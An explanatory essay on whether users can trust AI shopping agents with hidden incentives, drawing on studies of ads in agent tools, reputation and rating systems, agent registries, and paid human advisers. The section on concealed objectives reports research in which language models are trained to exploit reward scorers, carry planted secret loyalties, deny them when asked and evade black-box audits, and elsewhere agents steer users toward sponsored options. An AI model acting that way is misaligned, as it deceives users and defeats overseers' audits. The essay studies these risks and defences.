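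Averages across models can also hide large differences between them. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended the fifth hotel on a list only 3.7 points less often than the first. But for one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, being listed first raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by about 26 points.

An agent steered by a shop's sales practices looks the same to the user as one whose operator takes a commission. Higher spending doesn't prove a hidden incentive, since Zac and Gal found that shoppers using ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those using search, without getting better-rated products. A tester can separate the shop's influence from the operator's by running the same agent in a copy of the shop without those sales practices, as Li and colleagues did.

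### Advertisements that only the agent sees

Sellers can also reach an agent through its tools. Many agents call outside services, such as a product search, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The service's reply goes to the model, which decides what to tell the user. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101,363 of these services in November and found signs of advertising on 579 (0.57%). In response to test queries, 226 services returned advertisements.

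Only 9.3% of the 6,499 advertisements examined had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination. Many were affiliate links, which earn the service's operator a commission if the user buys. The operator may have added such a link to a result that would have appeared anyway, so the link alone is not evidence of steering.

The 0.57% is a share of services, not of usage, and one popular shopping tool could reach more people than thousands of obscure ones. The survey also lacked access to content behind logins.

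A label could help here more than it helped people choosing e-books. According to Pouryousef and colleagues, agents in earlier experiments were less likely to pick an item marked "Sponsored". The effect weakens when the agent is told it works for a booking platform. Even if the agent sees the label, it may not tell the user, as the flight tests suggest. Nobody has yet measured how often real agents tell users about these labels.

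Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of advertising in a deployed chatbot, by Lurie and others. The audit confirmed OpenAI's account of where advertisements appear in ChatGPT, but their placement can't show whether the answer would have been different without advertising.

### Searching for concealed objectives

A developer could also train a model so that it favours someone without being instructed to. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could discover such training. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scorers that developers use as a stand-in for human approval, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. Because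 only one team worked under that restriction, the result is suggestive but not a proper comparison of methods.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that had other models write a wide range of test questions, so questioning alone can reveal a good deal. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and extra training against confessing made it harder to find. The investigator also had an easier task than anyone checking a commercial product, because every model had a planted behaviour.

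To find an instruction like the one in the flight tests, an auditor would need to see the operator's instructions or test the finished product. Access to the model's internals and training data would not reveal it, because the operator adds it to the conversation and can change it overnight.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) argues that a loyalty is even harder to find by questioning when it appears only in certain conversations. Suppose an agent favours one hotel chain only when the user mentions a particular city, and one test question in 1,000 mentions that city. A tester who asks 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of never mentioning it. Detecting a rise from 10% to 30% in how often the agent recommends the chain takes 60 relevant answers, so the tester would have to ask about 60,000 questions. A tester who knew which city to ask about would need only 60, plus another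 60 for comparison.

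## Records of rating systems, from online marketplaces to registries of AI agents

Few users will have an audit of their shopping agent, but many will have ratings from other users. In a reputation system, users report how their purchases went, and later users consult those reports before they choose. A seller that treats one customer badly then loses business from others, so it has a reason to behave well even towards someone who will never come back. This works only if users report honestly, later users act on the reports, and the seller cares about keeping its record.

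### What a good record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much buyers will pay for a good record. John Swanson, one of the team, sold vintage postcards on eBay, where more than 2,000 buyers had rated him positively and one negatively. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. He gave the same service under every name, so buyers had little besides the record to judge him by.

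The team dropped two pairs because of a listing error. In the other 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under the new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more for lots under the established name, though the 95% interval runs from about 1% less to 19% more.

An 8% premium for a good record gives buyers only modest protection. If a lot would fetch $15 from a new seller, the record adds about $1.20. A seller who took the money for one lot and shipped nothing would gain as much as the record adds over about 13 sales.

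Complaints had no detectable effect on what buyers would pay in a second experiment, which used 35 more pairs. The team bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints on each, saying that the goods were not as described or in worse condition. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and findings from earlier observational studies were mixed on how much complaints matter.

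### Missing complaints and rising scores

Most records also look alike. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and that a seller with 98.2% was in the bottom tenth.

Part of the reason is that unhappy buyers often leave no rating. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reports that Nosko and Tadelis also found buyers less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one. Suppose 60% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20% of dissatisfied ones do. A seller that disappoints 5% of its buyers then gets 1.7% negative ratings, and one that disappoints 10% gets 3.6%. A platform knows how many people bought, so it could recover some of the missing information by measuring positive ratings as a share of all sales, which is 57% for the first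 seller and 54% for the second.

Ratings are more informative in a model that Hui and colleagues fitted to eBay data, identifying a seller's type with a likelihood above 95% after 25 transactions. Ratings can work this quickly only if good and bad sellers differ far more than agents A and B, which take about 1,100 purchases to tell apart.

Scores can also become less informative over time. Filippas and colleagues studied an online labour market where employers rate workers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%. Better work could explain some of this, so the team compared the stars with the written comments. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. The team estimates that more than half of the rise over a six-year period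 came from lower standards.

The site also collected private ratings for ten months without showing them to workers or other employers. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave at least four stars in public. The site then began to publish averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. The private ratings started to rise immediately. Employers were probably also reluctant to harm workers' prospects, since fear of an angry worker can't easily explain the rise.

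People may be less reluctant to give a bad rating to a software agent than to a person. Filippas and colleagues suggest that lower reluctance explains why ratings are more spread out in less personal settings, such as product reviews on Amazon. Users might be more reluctant to give a bad rating to an agent that chats like a friend.

### Bought reviews

Another weakness of product ratings is that sellers can buy them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. It found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. The reviewer bought the product, left five stars and got the price back, sometimes with a few extra dollars. Because the purchase was real, Amazon marked the review as a verified purchase.

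After recruiting began, the products' average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The improvement in ratings started to fade after two weeks. These are before-and-after comparisons, but a temporary change in Amazon's policy let the team confirm that manipulation has a large causal effect on sales.

Sherry He and colleagues conclude that fake reviews mostly promote low-quality products. When sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. Fake reviews might do little harm if they mainly helped good new products get noticed.

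### Satisfaction and loyalty

Even honest and complete ratings measure only users' satisfaction. On eBay that covers much of what matters, because a buyer can see that a postcard arrived torn. But a user whose agent passed over a better laptop doesn't know there is anything to complain about, and the readers whom chatbots persuaded to take a sponsored book would probably have rated the chatbot as highly as other readers did.

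If satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings at the rates assumed above, 92% of agent A's ratings would be positive (80% of its purchases are good), compared with 91% of agent B's (77% are good). Hidden overpayments would not lower B's ratings. B's operator could spend part of its commissions on making the service cheaper or friendlier, which users would notice, and end up with a better record than A.

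### Cheap identities

A bad record deters a seller only if the seller has to keep it. A seller can escape one by whitewashing, which means dropping the identity and starting again under a new one. A seller can also run Sybil identities, which are many accounts that one party controls while pretending they are independent. The eBay experiment shows how easily a seller could do either. Swanson ran seven extra identities for 12 weeks, and the team received no message suggesting that a bidder had noticed. In the second experiment, the team invented the accounts that left the negative reviews.

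Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed how whitewashing affects newcomers. As Resnick and colleagues summarise the argument, buyers have to put sellers with no record at some disadvantage, because otherwise a seller could easily escape the consequences of a bad record by taking a new name. Honest newcomers suffer the same disadvantage, since buyers can't tell them apart from cheats with new names.

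An agent that can change its name stays honest if

$$G < L + C,$$

where G is the one-time gain from cheating, L is the future income it loses while the new name builds up a record, and C is the cost of the new identity.

Suppose an established shopping agent handles $100,000 of purchases a month and earns a 2% fee, or $2,000. It could collect another 5% in secret commissions by steering every purchase for a month, so its gain from cheating, G, is $5,000. Its users would then find out, and the operator would start again under a new name at a cost of $10. For six months the new name would get a tenth of the old business and earn $200 a month instead of $2,000. The lost fees, L, would be $10,800, which is more than G, so the agent stays honest. If a new name could win full trust in two months, perhaps with bought ratings, L would be only $3,600 and cheating would be profitable.

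The condition also has to hold for newcomers. Suppose buyers are more generous and give a new name half as much business as an established one. L is then $6,000 over six months, which still looks sufficient. But a new agent could make an extra $2,500 by steering in its first month. Changing its name again would cost it only $1,000, from delaying its full income by a month, plus $10 for the identity. If it steered and changed its name every month, it could earn about $3,500 a month, more than the $2,000 an honest established agent earns. An established agent that understood this would cheat too. To prevent this in the example, either buyers would have to give newcomers less than about 29% of an established agent's business, or a new identity would have to cost more than $1,500, through a fee or a requirement to tie each agent to a legally responsible company.

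All of this assumes that users discover the steering. If they discover it with probability p, the agent's expected loss from cheating is only p × (L + C). In the original example, the agent stays honest only if p is above 46%. The chance that a shopping agent's user notices may be much lower.

### Agents that can abandon an identity

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, develop a fuller version of this condition with AI agents in mind. An agent's record has a score, F, and a maturity, M, which measures how much evidence supports the score. Together they determine v, the volume of business that users entrust to the agent. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee f on that volume or takes a larger share θ and damages or abandons its record. Leaving out the costs of good service and of tying up a deposit, it cheats if

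$$(\theta-f-\kappa^S)\,v-\kappa^R > \beta\,(V_{\text{honest}}-V_{\text{after}}).$$

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. It includes κˢ, the share of the volume that the agent has deposited and would forfeit, and κᴿ, the cost of starting again. The right side is the future value the agent gives up by cheating, where β is how much it values the next period relative to this one. In the shopping example, θ is 7% and f is 2%.

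They find that a better reputation can make cheating more tempting, because it gives the agent more business to exploit now as well as more future income to lose. In the shopping example, each extra dollar of monthly business adds 5 cents to the gain from cheating. If a new name takes six months to establish, the same dollar adds 12 cents to the income lost, so growth makes the agent safer to rely on. If it takes two months, the dollar adds only 4 cents to the income lost, so the agent becomes more tempted to cheat as it grows, and a long record would be a poor reason to trust it with a large purchase.

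Cheating is also more attractive if an agent keeps part of its record afterwards. An agent with thousands of good ratings may lose little from one bad one, so it can cheat and keep its name. Gatta and colleagues show that, with the value of future business held fixed, a system that forces cheats to start from nothing deters cheating more than one that lowers their score.

A deposit can make up for a weak reputation system. Suppose the agent that needs only two months to rebuild its record has deposited 2% of its monthly volume. Cheating would then gain it $3,000, less than the $3,610 it would lose. But deposits make honest work less profitable, and someone has to establish that the agent cheated. The model also applies only if cheating leaves the agent in a worse position afterwards, so it doesn't cover steering that nobody notices.

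### A public registry of AI agents

A registry launched this year shows what can happen when identities cost almost nothing. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum network on 29 January 2026 and has three parts:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and can point to a file that describes its services.
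- The reputation registry holds ratings from the agent's clients.
- The validation registry would hold independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running on the networks studied by mid-May.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three networks up to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
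| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

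Most of the registered agents are little more than reserved names. On Ethereum, 53% never pointed to a file at all.

Anyone except an agent's registered owner or operator can rate it, and raters don't have to show that they have used it. An owner can still rate their own agent by sending a little money to a new wallet and rating from there. On each network, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

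If scores ran from 0 to 100, raising an agent's average from m to a target τ would take

$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}\right\rceil$$

perfect ratings, where n is the number it already has. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90, at a total cost of about one cent on Base. The median agent on each network would need just one.

The registry does not limit scores to 100, so an attacker can do even more damage. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Reviewers also use the same field for star ratings, yes-or-no checks and an agent's revenue in dollars, so an overall average has no clear meaning. A median would resist extreme values, but it wouldn't fix the mixed scales.

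To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source. A shared source does not prove coordination, since unrelated people could receive their first funds from the same exchange. But in the largest groups, reviewers went through many agents giving the same few scores and labels, which looks more like software than customers. On BNB Smart Chain, only 45 reviewers were flagged, 59.2% of the total, but they submitted nearly all the ratings.

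Some of the flagged ratings had lowered agents' scores. Among agents that still had other ratings, removing the flagged ratings lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. The larger effect on BNB Smart Chain and Base was that most rated agents had no ratings left.

The sums at stake are still small. Among the Base agents whose payments the team could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents. That is 259 times the price of a false rating, but hardly enough to attract serious fraud or sustain an honest business. The study did not measure whether false ratings cost anyone money, so it is stronger evidence of how cheaply people can forge ratings than of how much harm forged ratings do.

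Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a real payment or task. This would raise the cost of a false rating but not prevent it. Amazon's paid reviewers had really bought the products they reviewed, and an agent's operator can pay itself from a second wallet.

### Ratings based on payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) infers trust from payments rather than ratings. The team worked at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments, so their employer benefits if people trust this market.

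If a user's software pays a weather service, and another customer of that service also pays a mapping service, Anduin counts this in favor of recommending the mapping service to the user. The strength of the recommendation depends on how much the user paid the weather service and how much the other customer paid each service.

The simplest version treats each payment as a pipe that can carry the amount paid, and the rating is the most that could flow from the user to the mapping service. Say the user has paid the weather service $4, one other customer has paid each service $8, and a second has paid each service $1. The mapping service's rating is then 4, because only $4 can leave the user. This version produced many ties. The version that Ramji and colleagues prefer multiplies the user's $4 by the number of customers who have paid both services. There are two here, so up to $8 can leave the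 user and the rating rises to 8.

A fraudster can invent thousands of customers and have them pay its own service, since it gets the money back minus fees. But to connect those customers to the user, it has to pay a service the user already uses, and it doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fraudster that spends m dollars on such payments can't get a rating above m, however many identities it creates.

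They tested the method on 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. They calculated ratings from 90 days of payments and tested whether those ratings predicted which new provider each of 813 buyers would pay next. They also calculated what it would cost to push a fraudulent provider up every buyer's list.

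| Rule for ranking providers | Buyer's next new provider ranked first | Cost of reaching first place for all buyers | Cost of reaching the top ten for all buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of customers shared with the buyer's providers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin, preferred version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin was no more accurate than counting shared customers, but it made reaching first place about 23 times as expensive. (A variant that measured payments differently reached 23.6%, but the team calculated the cost of attacks only for the version in the table.) The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Attacking one rich buyer costs less relative to what that buyer has spent. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and a fraudster could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291. The attack would be profitable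 if the fraudster expected to take more than $291 from the buyer.

The method can't help a buyer who has never paid anyone, or rate a provider that no connected customer has paid. It treats several agents that share a wallet as one customer. The security proof assumes that the fraudster controls none of the buyer's current providers, because otherwise the fraudster could pay itself and lose only the fees. Of the 136,646 buyers in the data, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and the accuracy figures cover only the 813 of them who tried a new provider that at least two buyers had already paid.

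The larger problem for a user worried about hidden incentives is that a payment shows only that someone bought the service. A customer who tried a service once and left disappointed still counts in its favour, and about half of the buyer–provider pairs had only a single payment. Counting the days on which a customer paid improved accuracy to 25.5%, probably because it gives more weight to customers who return. But people also return to an agent that steers them without their noticing. Such an agent could earn a high rating from real customers without fraud, and the proof treats payments from honest customers as evidence of genuine service.

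*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits what users can lose instead of ranking providers. Participants extend limited amounts of trust to each other, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the provider. If honest participants have extended $10 of trust on each of two links to a fraudster's accounts, they can have at most $20 at risk at any time. In tests, the limit held with up to 10,000 false identities.

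The system needs a starting group of trusted participants. Approving a common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents, which would be trivial when buying a laptop, but the median payment in Anduin's data was one cent. Good or neutral feedback makes the trust available again, while bad feedback uses it up. A user who doesn't notice an overcharge will probably leave good feedback, so the same trust can support the next overcharge.

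## Field studies of paid human advisers and the rules that bind them

In the United States, people who sell investments must register with a regulator, and anyone can look up their disciplinary record. Their clients therefore have protections that users of AI agents mostly lack. Researchers have sent trained actors to pose as clients to test how good the advice is with these protections in place.

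### Mystery shoppers in Boston

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent actors to financial advisers around Boston to ask how to invest their retirement savings. The actors made more than 250 visits (Schoar 2015, *Middle Class Economics Forum*) and showed the advisers different portfolios. Some actors chased funds that had recently done well, a habit that suits an adviser who earns fees. Others held a lot of their employer's stock or owned cheap index funds, which track a whole market, and advisers gain little from either.

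Advisers encouraged clients to buy index funds in only 7.5% of the visits, although research suggests these funds suit the average investor best. In half of the visits, they strongly pushed actively managed funds, which charge more because a manager picks the investments. When they mentioned fees at all, they usually played them down.

Advisers pushed actively managed funds even to clients who already held a diversified, low-fee portfolio. This is better evidence of steering than a failure to correct a client's mistakes, because an adviser who was merely lazy would have left a good portfolio alone.

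### Life insurance in India

*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) studied a market where good advice is easier to define. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life insurance combines cover with savings. In the working version, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) calculate that a term policy plus a savings account can be worth over six times as much as a whole life policy.

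A clear standard for judging advice matters because an audit's result can depend on it. A European Commission study of 1,200 mystery-shopping visits rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. But Anagol and colleagues point out that the study counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky, even though a diversified portfolio should include shares under standard theory.

The Indian agents had a strong reason to sell whole life insurance. When clients sought affordable cover, agents who recommended whole life typically proposed 522,000 rupees of cover for about 28,000 rupees a year, while those who recommended term proposed 2.3 million rupees of cover for about 31,000. At the term rate, 522,000 rupees of cover would cost about 7,000 rupees a year. One bank capped first-year commissions at 35% for whole life and 25% for term, so an agent there could earn up to 9,800 rupees on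 the whole life policy but about 1,800 on the same amount of term cover.

In the first two dozen pilot visits, every agent recommended whole life insurance or a similar policy. The team then added a line to the script saying that the client preferred to save in a bank, after which 9% of agents recommended term insurance. In the main experiment, among clients for whom term was the better policy, 5% of agents recommended only term and 74% recommended only whole life.

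Some of the bad advice may have come from ignorance. One agent said that "term insurance is not for women", which could be an honest mistake or a sales tactic, and a client can't tell which from the words alone. The published version of the paper includes a survey of agents because both commissions and limited product knowledge could explain the bad advice.

### Informed clients and rival agents

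The actors varied what they told agents about their needs, beliefs and knowledge. The table shows how each statement changed the advice, in percentage points.

| What the client conveyed | Recommendation included term | Recommendation was term only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I need affordable cover" | +12 | +1.5, could be chance |
| "I have heard that term is good" | +10 | +2 |
| Familiarity with the types of policy | +10 | no clear change |
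| A suggestion from another agent, not a friend | no clear change | no clear change |
| The same, when the client needed term but had heard that whole life was good | +10 | no clear change |

The agents' advice depended about as much on what clients had heard as on what they needed, even when the two conflicted. In this way, the agents behaved somewhat like a chatbot trained to please its users.

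Knowledgeable clients did slightly better, though the evidence is weaker than for the first two rows. Agents usually responded to them by adding a term policy to the whole life policy they were already selling, so these clients got more cover but still bought the product that paid the agent well.

Mentioning a rival agent helped mainly where the first agent could win business by correcting a mistake. This gives limited support to the theory that competition makes advisers honest. The experiment changed only one agent's belief about one client, so it can't show what would happen if all clients compared agents. People may also be slow to compare them. Anagol and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which people saw the value of a second opinion on dental work but were reluctant to seek one if they already had a dentist.

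### A disclosure rule for one product

On 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, a type of whole life insurance that invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the only new information was how much of those charges went to them.

The actors in this experiment opened by asking about unit-linked policies. Before the rule, agents recommended them in 80% to 90% of visits. Immediately afterwards, the rate fell to between 40% and 65%. But agents recommended ordinary whole life insurance instead, which paid them higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. They were no more likely to recommend term insurance. A larger share of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer, which explains part of the fall but probably not most of it. Adjusting for this and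 other differences reduced the estimated fall from 25 percentage points to 19.

The advisers in the coin and house experiments exaggerated more after disclosing a conflict, whereas these agents switched to a product that the rule didn't cover. Similarly, if a labelling rule covered advertisements but not commissions, an AI company could take more of its income from commissions.

Germany tried a broader rule that required advisers, before giving advice, to explain in detail how they were paid. Schoar says the rule had no noticeable effect because an adviser can easily overwhelm the client with information.

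### What a public record does

Every registered adviser in the United States has an entry in BrokerCheck, a free online database. Advisers keep the same entry when they change firms, which largely prevents whitewashing, or escaping a bad record by starting again under a new identity. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used such records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* to study how far the records discipline advisers. They counted an adviser as having a misconduct record after events such as a customer dispute that ended in a settlement, a regulatory offence or dismissal for cause.

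About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) report that 44% of those who lost their jobs were working in the industry again within a year. So of every 100 offenders, about 50 kept their jobs and another 22 soon found new ones. Offenders were still penalized, since they spent longer out of work and moved to firms that paid about 10% less.

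Clients could have reduced their risk by checking advisers' misconduct records, because advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. If 7% of advisers have a record, they account for about 35% of new misconduct, and a client who avoided them all would cut the risk by about 30%.

Many clients evidently didn't check advisers' records. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers and in counties with older and less educated populations. Firms that hired more offenders were also less likely to dismiss people for new misconduct. This suggests that some firms specialise in clients who don't check records, while others use a clean record to attract clients who do. The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers did not observe which clients had checked.

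Publicity seems to have influenced firms more directly. In 2016 the team listed the 20 firms with the highest share of offenders. Egan said in the American Economic Association's *Service quality in the financial advisory industry* (2024) that this share later fell from about 12.3% to 11% at the listed firms but hardly changed at the next 20.

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2024), in *The Problem of Good Conduct among Financial Advisers*, describe this as a 10% reduction in misconduct. But the figures count advisers with past records, not new offences, so a firm can lower its figure by dismissing offenders, who may then find work elsewhere. The firms with the highest rates were also the most likely to improve somewhat by chance.

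A clean record also doesn't show whether an adviser steers clients in ways the rules allow. An adviser who talks a client out of a low-fee index fund may have broken no rule, and the client may never complain. Few of the mystery shoppers in Boston would have found a warning on BrokerCheck about the advice they were going to get. A register of AI agents that recorded only proven violations would also miss steering that breaks no rule.

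### Bans on commission

A ban removes the incentive instead of telling the client about it. India banned the sales charges that paid mutual fund brokers in 2009, and Britain and Australia announced bans on commissions for independent financial advisers, due to start in 2012. Schoar worried that Britain's rule would favour advisers who belonged to a fund company over independent ones, or lead to other kinds of side payment, though these were predictions rather than findings.

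The usual objection to banning commissions is that people with small savings would lose access to advice. Suppose an hour of advice costs $300 to provide and commissions are 3%. A client who invests $100,000 brings in $3,000, while one who invests $5,000 brings in $150. The adviser can afford to see both because the first client's commission covers the shortfall on the second. If clients had to pay for the hour themselves, the second would spend 6% of their savings on it, and many people in that position would go without advice.

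How much they would lose depends on the advice. A client in India might be better off with no agent than with one who sells them a whole life policy, unless they would otherwise have bought no insurance. Anagol and colleagues quote a 1906 magazine article arguing that people had to be "clubbed into" insuring themselves, but their experiments didn't measure the benefit of persuading people to buy insurance. They also cite a model by Inderst and Ottaviani in which commissions motivate advisers to learn what suits each client.

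The objection is weaker for AI agents because an extra conversation with one costs far less than an hour of a human adviser's time. It still partly applies, because advertising helps pay for free plans such as ChatGPT's.

Schoar's worry about independent advisers applies even more to shopping agents. If a law banned agents from taking commissions from merchants, Amazon's own agent could still favour the products that earned Amazon the most. An independent agent would have to charge its users or find another source of income. The ban could therefore push shoppers towards the agents with the most direct interest in what they buy.

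### A legal duty to put the client first

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the client's best interests. In the Boston visits, advisers who owed this duty gave better and less biased advice than those who were only brokers. They were less likely to move clients out of index funds or to encourage mistaken beliefs. But the advisers had chosen their roles, so the difference may partly reflect more careful people choosing roles that carry the duty.

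*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) models which firms enter the market and what advice they give to work out why fiduciary duty has an effect. The duty could raise firms' fixed costs, such as legal compliance, which would drive some firms out. It could also make bad advice more expensive to give, for example through the risk of a lawsuit, which would change how the remaining firms behave.

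The distinction matters because higher fixed costs could drive out a good small firm as easily as a bad one. Bhattacharya and colleagues find both effects. In their simulations, every further tightening of the duty improved the quality of advice, though the results for rules stricter than any yet tried depend on the model. Better advice on average also doesn't mean that everyone who wanted an adviser could still find one.

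A fiduciary duty is less likely to stop outright misconduct than to curb advice that is legal but serves the adviser. Egan said in the interview that offenders already break a lower standard, so raising it might not change what they do. Egan and colleagues also found that offenders lost and regained jobs in similar ways whether or not they owed the duty.

Clients may not know when the duty applies. About half of American brokers are also registered as investment advisers, and their legal duty depends on which role they are acting in. An AI agent might discuss a user's back pain and then sell them a mattress in the same conversation. If a duty of loyalty covered the advice but not the sale, the user would have no way to tell when it stopped applying.

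Schoar argues that courts should judge whether the advice was sound when the adviser gave it, not whether the investment later lost money. This test would also suit AI agents, because how a purchase turns out doesn't reliably show whether the agent was loyal to the user or steered them. The operator may also have a full record of the conversation, while courts hearing disputes with human advisers often have to rely on two people's memories.

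### Why a trust seal can be a bad sign

Clients who can't judge an adviser may look for a certificate from someone who can. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* tested whether such certificates are reliable for websites. Edelman checked sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known seller of website trust seals, against ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software tested downloads for spyware and submitted new email addresses to see which sites sent spam. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, and the difference remained among complex commercial sites.

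The explanation is adverse selection, which means that a deal appeals most to the people the other side has most reason to avoid. A famous shop gains little from a seal because customers already trust it. A site that sends spam gains more, so it is more likely to apply.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 websites are bad, and that 20% of the bad sites and 8% of the good ones apply for a seal. The applicants would then be 10 bad sites and 76 good ones.

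| Bad applicants rejected | Bad sites among those with a seal | Bad sites among those without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 11.6% | 4.4% |
| half | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| nine in ten | 1.3% | 5.3% |

In this example, the seal is a good sign only if the certifier rejects more than six in ten bad applicants. If it rejects only half, the seal misleads anyone who relies on it.

Certifiers may have little reason to be that strict. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman notes that some are paid for each certificate they issue and earn nothing by rejecting an applicant. But a seal that applicants pay for can still be useful. According to Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo?*, SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 284 sites with a rival seal, BBBOnline, as bad. Sites with the BBBOnline seal paid up to $5,000 a year, but they also had to pass a detailed evaluation and join a local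 branch of the Better Business Bureau.

TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. This is a fair objection to treating their ratings as measures of the same thing. But TRUSTe also said its own programme would err towards rating companies as trustworthy, and that kind of leniency attracts bad applicants. A "trusted agent" badge would have the same weakness if AI companies could buy it without passing a test that disloyal agents usually fail.

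### Sending mystery shoppers to an AI agent

Audits of human advisers give better evidence about a market than about any one adviser. The team in India spaced repeat visits to an agent at least four weeks apart, partly so that the agent wouldn't discover the study. A tester can question an AI agent without such gaps, as in the flight tests, and so get strong evidence about a single product. The tester also doesn't have to account for differences in charm between actors.

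An AI agent's record may go out of date much faster than a human adviser's. An adviser's record predicts later misconduct partly because the adviser is still the same person with the same habits. An AI agent can keep its name while its operator changes its instructions. If the operator steered users for ten days in a 90-day quarter, a test on one randomly chosen day would have an 11% chance of falling on one of those days. Weekly tests would detect any ten-day period of steering that applied to all users.

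Audits that use test accounts could miss biased advice aimed at particular users. The insurance agents in India adjusted their advice after talking to a client for about 35 minutes, with little to go on but what the client told them. An AI agent may have months of conversations and purchases from which to infer which users compare prices. An actor can pretend to know nothing about insurance, but a new test account has no such history, and an operator could easily recognise thousands of nearly identical requests.

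## Designs that would help users calibrate their trust

Agent B can keep steering users because they don't know who pays it, never see what it left out, and make too few purchases to notice a pattern. They also can't stop its owner from changing the agent, or its name, when its record turns bad. Most of the remedies are still proposals or prototypes, so much of the evidence for them comes from human advisers, laboratory games and tests of models.

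### A statement of who pays

The simplest way to reveal an agent's incentives is a short form, in the same format for every agent, that states who pays the agent and for what. B's form might read, "Hotels: 5% to 15% of the price, from some chains. Other purchases: nothing from sellers. Last changed 3 November." The form should include the range of rates because unequal rates give B a reason to prefer some hotels over others. It should include the date so that users can tell which evidence about the agent predates the latest change in payments and is too old to rely on.

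*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), proposes requiring companies to disclose referral fees, affiliate relationships and revenue sharing that could influence an agent's decisions. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) goes further and proposes requiring an agent with a conflict of interest to disclose it, remove it or refuse the job. For example, an agent with a conflict of interest over hotel bookings could refuse to make them and still be useful for everything else.

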